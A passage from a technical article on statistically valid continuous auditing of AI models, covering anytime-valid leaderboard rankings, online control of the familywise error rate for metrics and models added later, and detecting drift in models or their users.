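| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 2% | 1% | 85% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 17% | 21% | 82% |

They conclude that allowing unlimited looks loses little statistical power at the halfway point. But the comparison favours their method, because their method accounts for the benchmark being finite and the bootstrap does not. With half of the questions scored, accounting for this makes the standard error 29% smaller, so a bootstrap that did so would have confirmed more. The finite benchmark also explains the high figures in the last column, since the ranking on that benchmark is known exactly once every question has been scored.

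The evaluator may drop a model as soon as its question is settled, for example whether it belongs in the top three, which can save a lot of computation. On MMLU, answering that question for all 395 models took 6.2% of the full evaluation, since most were far from the top.

*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies leaderboards that repeat the whole benchmark, where the uncertainty comes from models giving different answers each time. On GSM8K, 9 of the 20 single-run rankings differed from the ranking over all 20 runs, always among three closely matched models. Dependent answers can cause false alarms even in methods that allow unlimited looks, so the paper's bettors can treat whole dialogues as units. The runs must also be independent, and a shared cache could break this assumption without this showing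 in the table of scores.

Neither method applies directly to Chatbot Arena's votes. Khosravi and Huo's method requires a single ability score for each model, but in head-to-head votes, model A may usually beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. They cite a separate betting method for such contests. They also note that being allowed to check results early does not correct for the selective publication of privately tested variants.

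### Metrics and models added later

If an auditor thinks of a new metric after seeing the results, the bettor for that metric has to start with 1 unit and bet only on later cases, because the earlier ones are already known. The new hypothesis also needs its own share of the permitted error.

If the auditor knows the maximum number of hypotheses, each can have an equal share. Otherwise, the shares have to shrink fast enough that even an endless list adds up to no more than α. One such schedule gives the *k*th hypothesis

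αₖ = 6α / (π²*k*²),

which works because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. With α = 5%, it gives these values:

| Hypothesis | Permitted error | Wealth needed | Data needed, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0304 | 33 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.0076 | 132 | 1.4 |
| 10th | 0.0003 | 3,290 | 2.3 |

The last column assumes that every bettor's wealth grows at the same rate. By Bonferroni's argument, the schedule limits the familywise error rate to 5% under any dependence between the tests. The auditor has to count every hypothesis tested, including those that were not rejected. The tenth hypothesis gets a much stricter threshold than the 0.005 that each would have had if the auditor had declared all ten at the start.

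*Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) studies the general case of shares proportional to 1/*k*^*q*, with *q* greater than 1. With *q* = 1.5, the first hypothesis gets 0.0191 and the tenth gets 0.0006, which is twice the tenth's share in the table. But every such schedule eventually leaves almost nothing for new hypotheses, a problem *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) calls "alpha-death". This is less serious when cases keep arriving, because a bettor with a high threshold can keep betting as data accumulate. Under the table's schedule, even the 100th hypothesis needs only 3.6 times as much data as the first.

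Some procedures use up less of the allowed error on hypotheses that appear to be false, which leaves more for later tests. Jankovic, Fischer and Brannath (2024), in *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics*, point out that these procedures can fail when p-values are dependent, as they usually are in an audit. If two tests are positively correlated, a misleadingly low first p-value makes a low second one more likely, and it also leads the procedure to test the second hypothesis less strictly. The paper's own procedures use weights that stabilize as the sample grows. They allow any dependence, but their error control is only a large-sample approximation, as with multiple marginal models.

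New models on a leaderboard also need a share of the error budget. Khosravi and Huo require a fixed set of models and suggest reserving part of the budget for future entrants. If the 20 original models get the first share in the table, confirming any of their 380 possible leads under the simple rule requires a wealth of about 12,500. A 21st model adds 40 possible leads, and if these get the second share, confirming any of them requires a wealth of about 5,300. If the new model's developers tuned it on the old questions, it must also be tested on new ones.

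### When the model or its users change

Drift, a change over time in the model or in the people who use it, changes the quantity that the audit estimates. If the loan model wrongly flags 25% of the first 400 under-25s who repaid and 15% of the next 400, the running average is 20%, which describes neither period. A narrow interval around 20% would mislead an applicant who wants to know how the model works now.

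Chugg and colleagues keep their test valid by changing the null hypothesis to "the gap between the groups is zero at every point in time". An alarm then shows that a gap existed at some point, but it may have closed since. In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. Betting kept its error rate within the limit and detected the change. The permutation tests with a halving error budget sometimes raised too many false alarms, because shuffling is valid only if old and new cases are interchangeable.

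A long period of acceptable performance can also delay an alarm. Suppose the loan model's false positive rate is 15% for 400 applicants and then rises to 25%. By then, a bettor who always stakes 6.25% of their current wealth has about 0.0002 units left and needs about 1,560 more applicants to reach 20, compared with about 400 when starting from 1 unit. Bettors who lower their stakes after losses, as those in Chugg and colleagues' method can, lose less.

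Another remedy is to reset the accumulated evidence to its starting value whenever it falls below that value. CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from industrial quality control, does this, and Roy and colleagues apply it to fairness gaps in medical models. With resets, the method will eventually raise a false alarm, so it cannot limit the probability of ever raising one. Roy and colleagues therefore report the average time until a false alarm and the delay in detecting a real change. They describe their work as an initial probe, not a validated tool for monitoring patients' care.

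Models can drift without announcement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in the developer's interface, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Smaller changes are harder to interpret. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and treats this as a sign of a silent change. A single failure could also be chance, since an earlier study found that the same version of a model gave different answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions, depending on the model.

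Auditors can prevent some of these problems by testing a fixed version of the model and starting a new bettor, with a new share of the error budget, whenever the version changes. To handle changes in who uses the model, Chugg and colleagues weight each case by how common such people are in a chosen population relative to how often the audit samples them, so the estimate refers to that population even if the mix of users shifts. Auditors must know the population's make-up, or at least how far off an estimate of it could be, and large weights slow the detection of real disparities.
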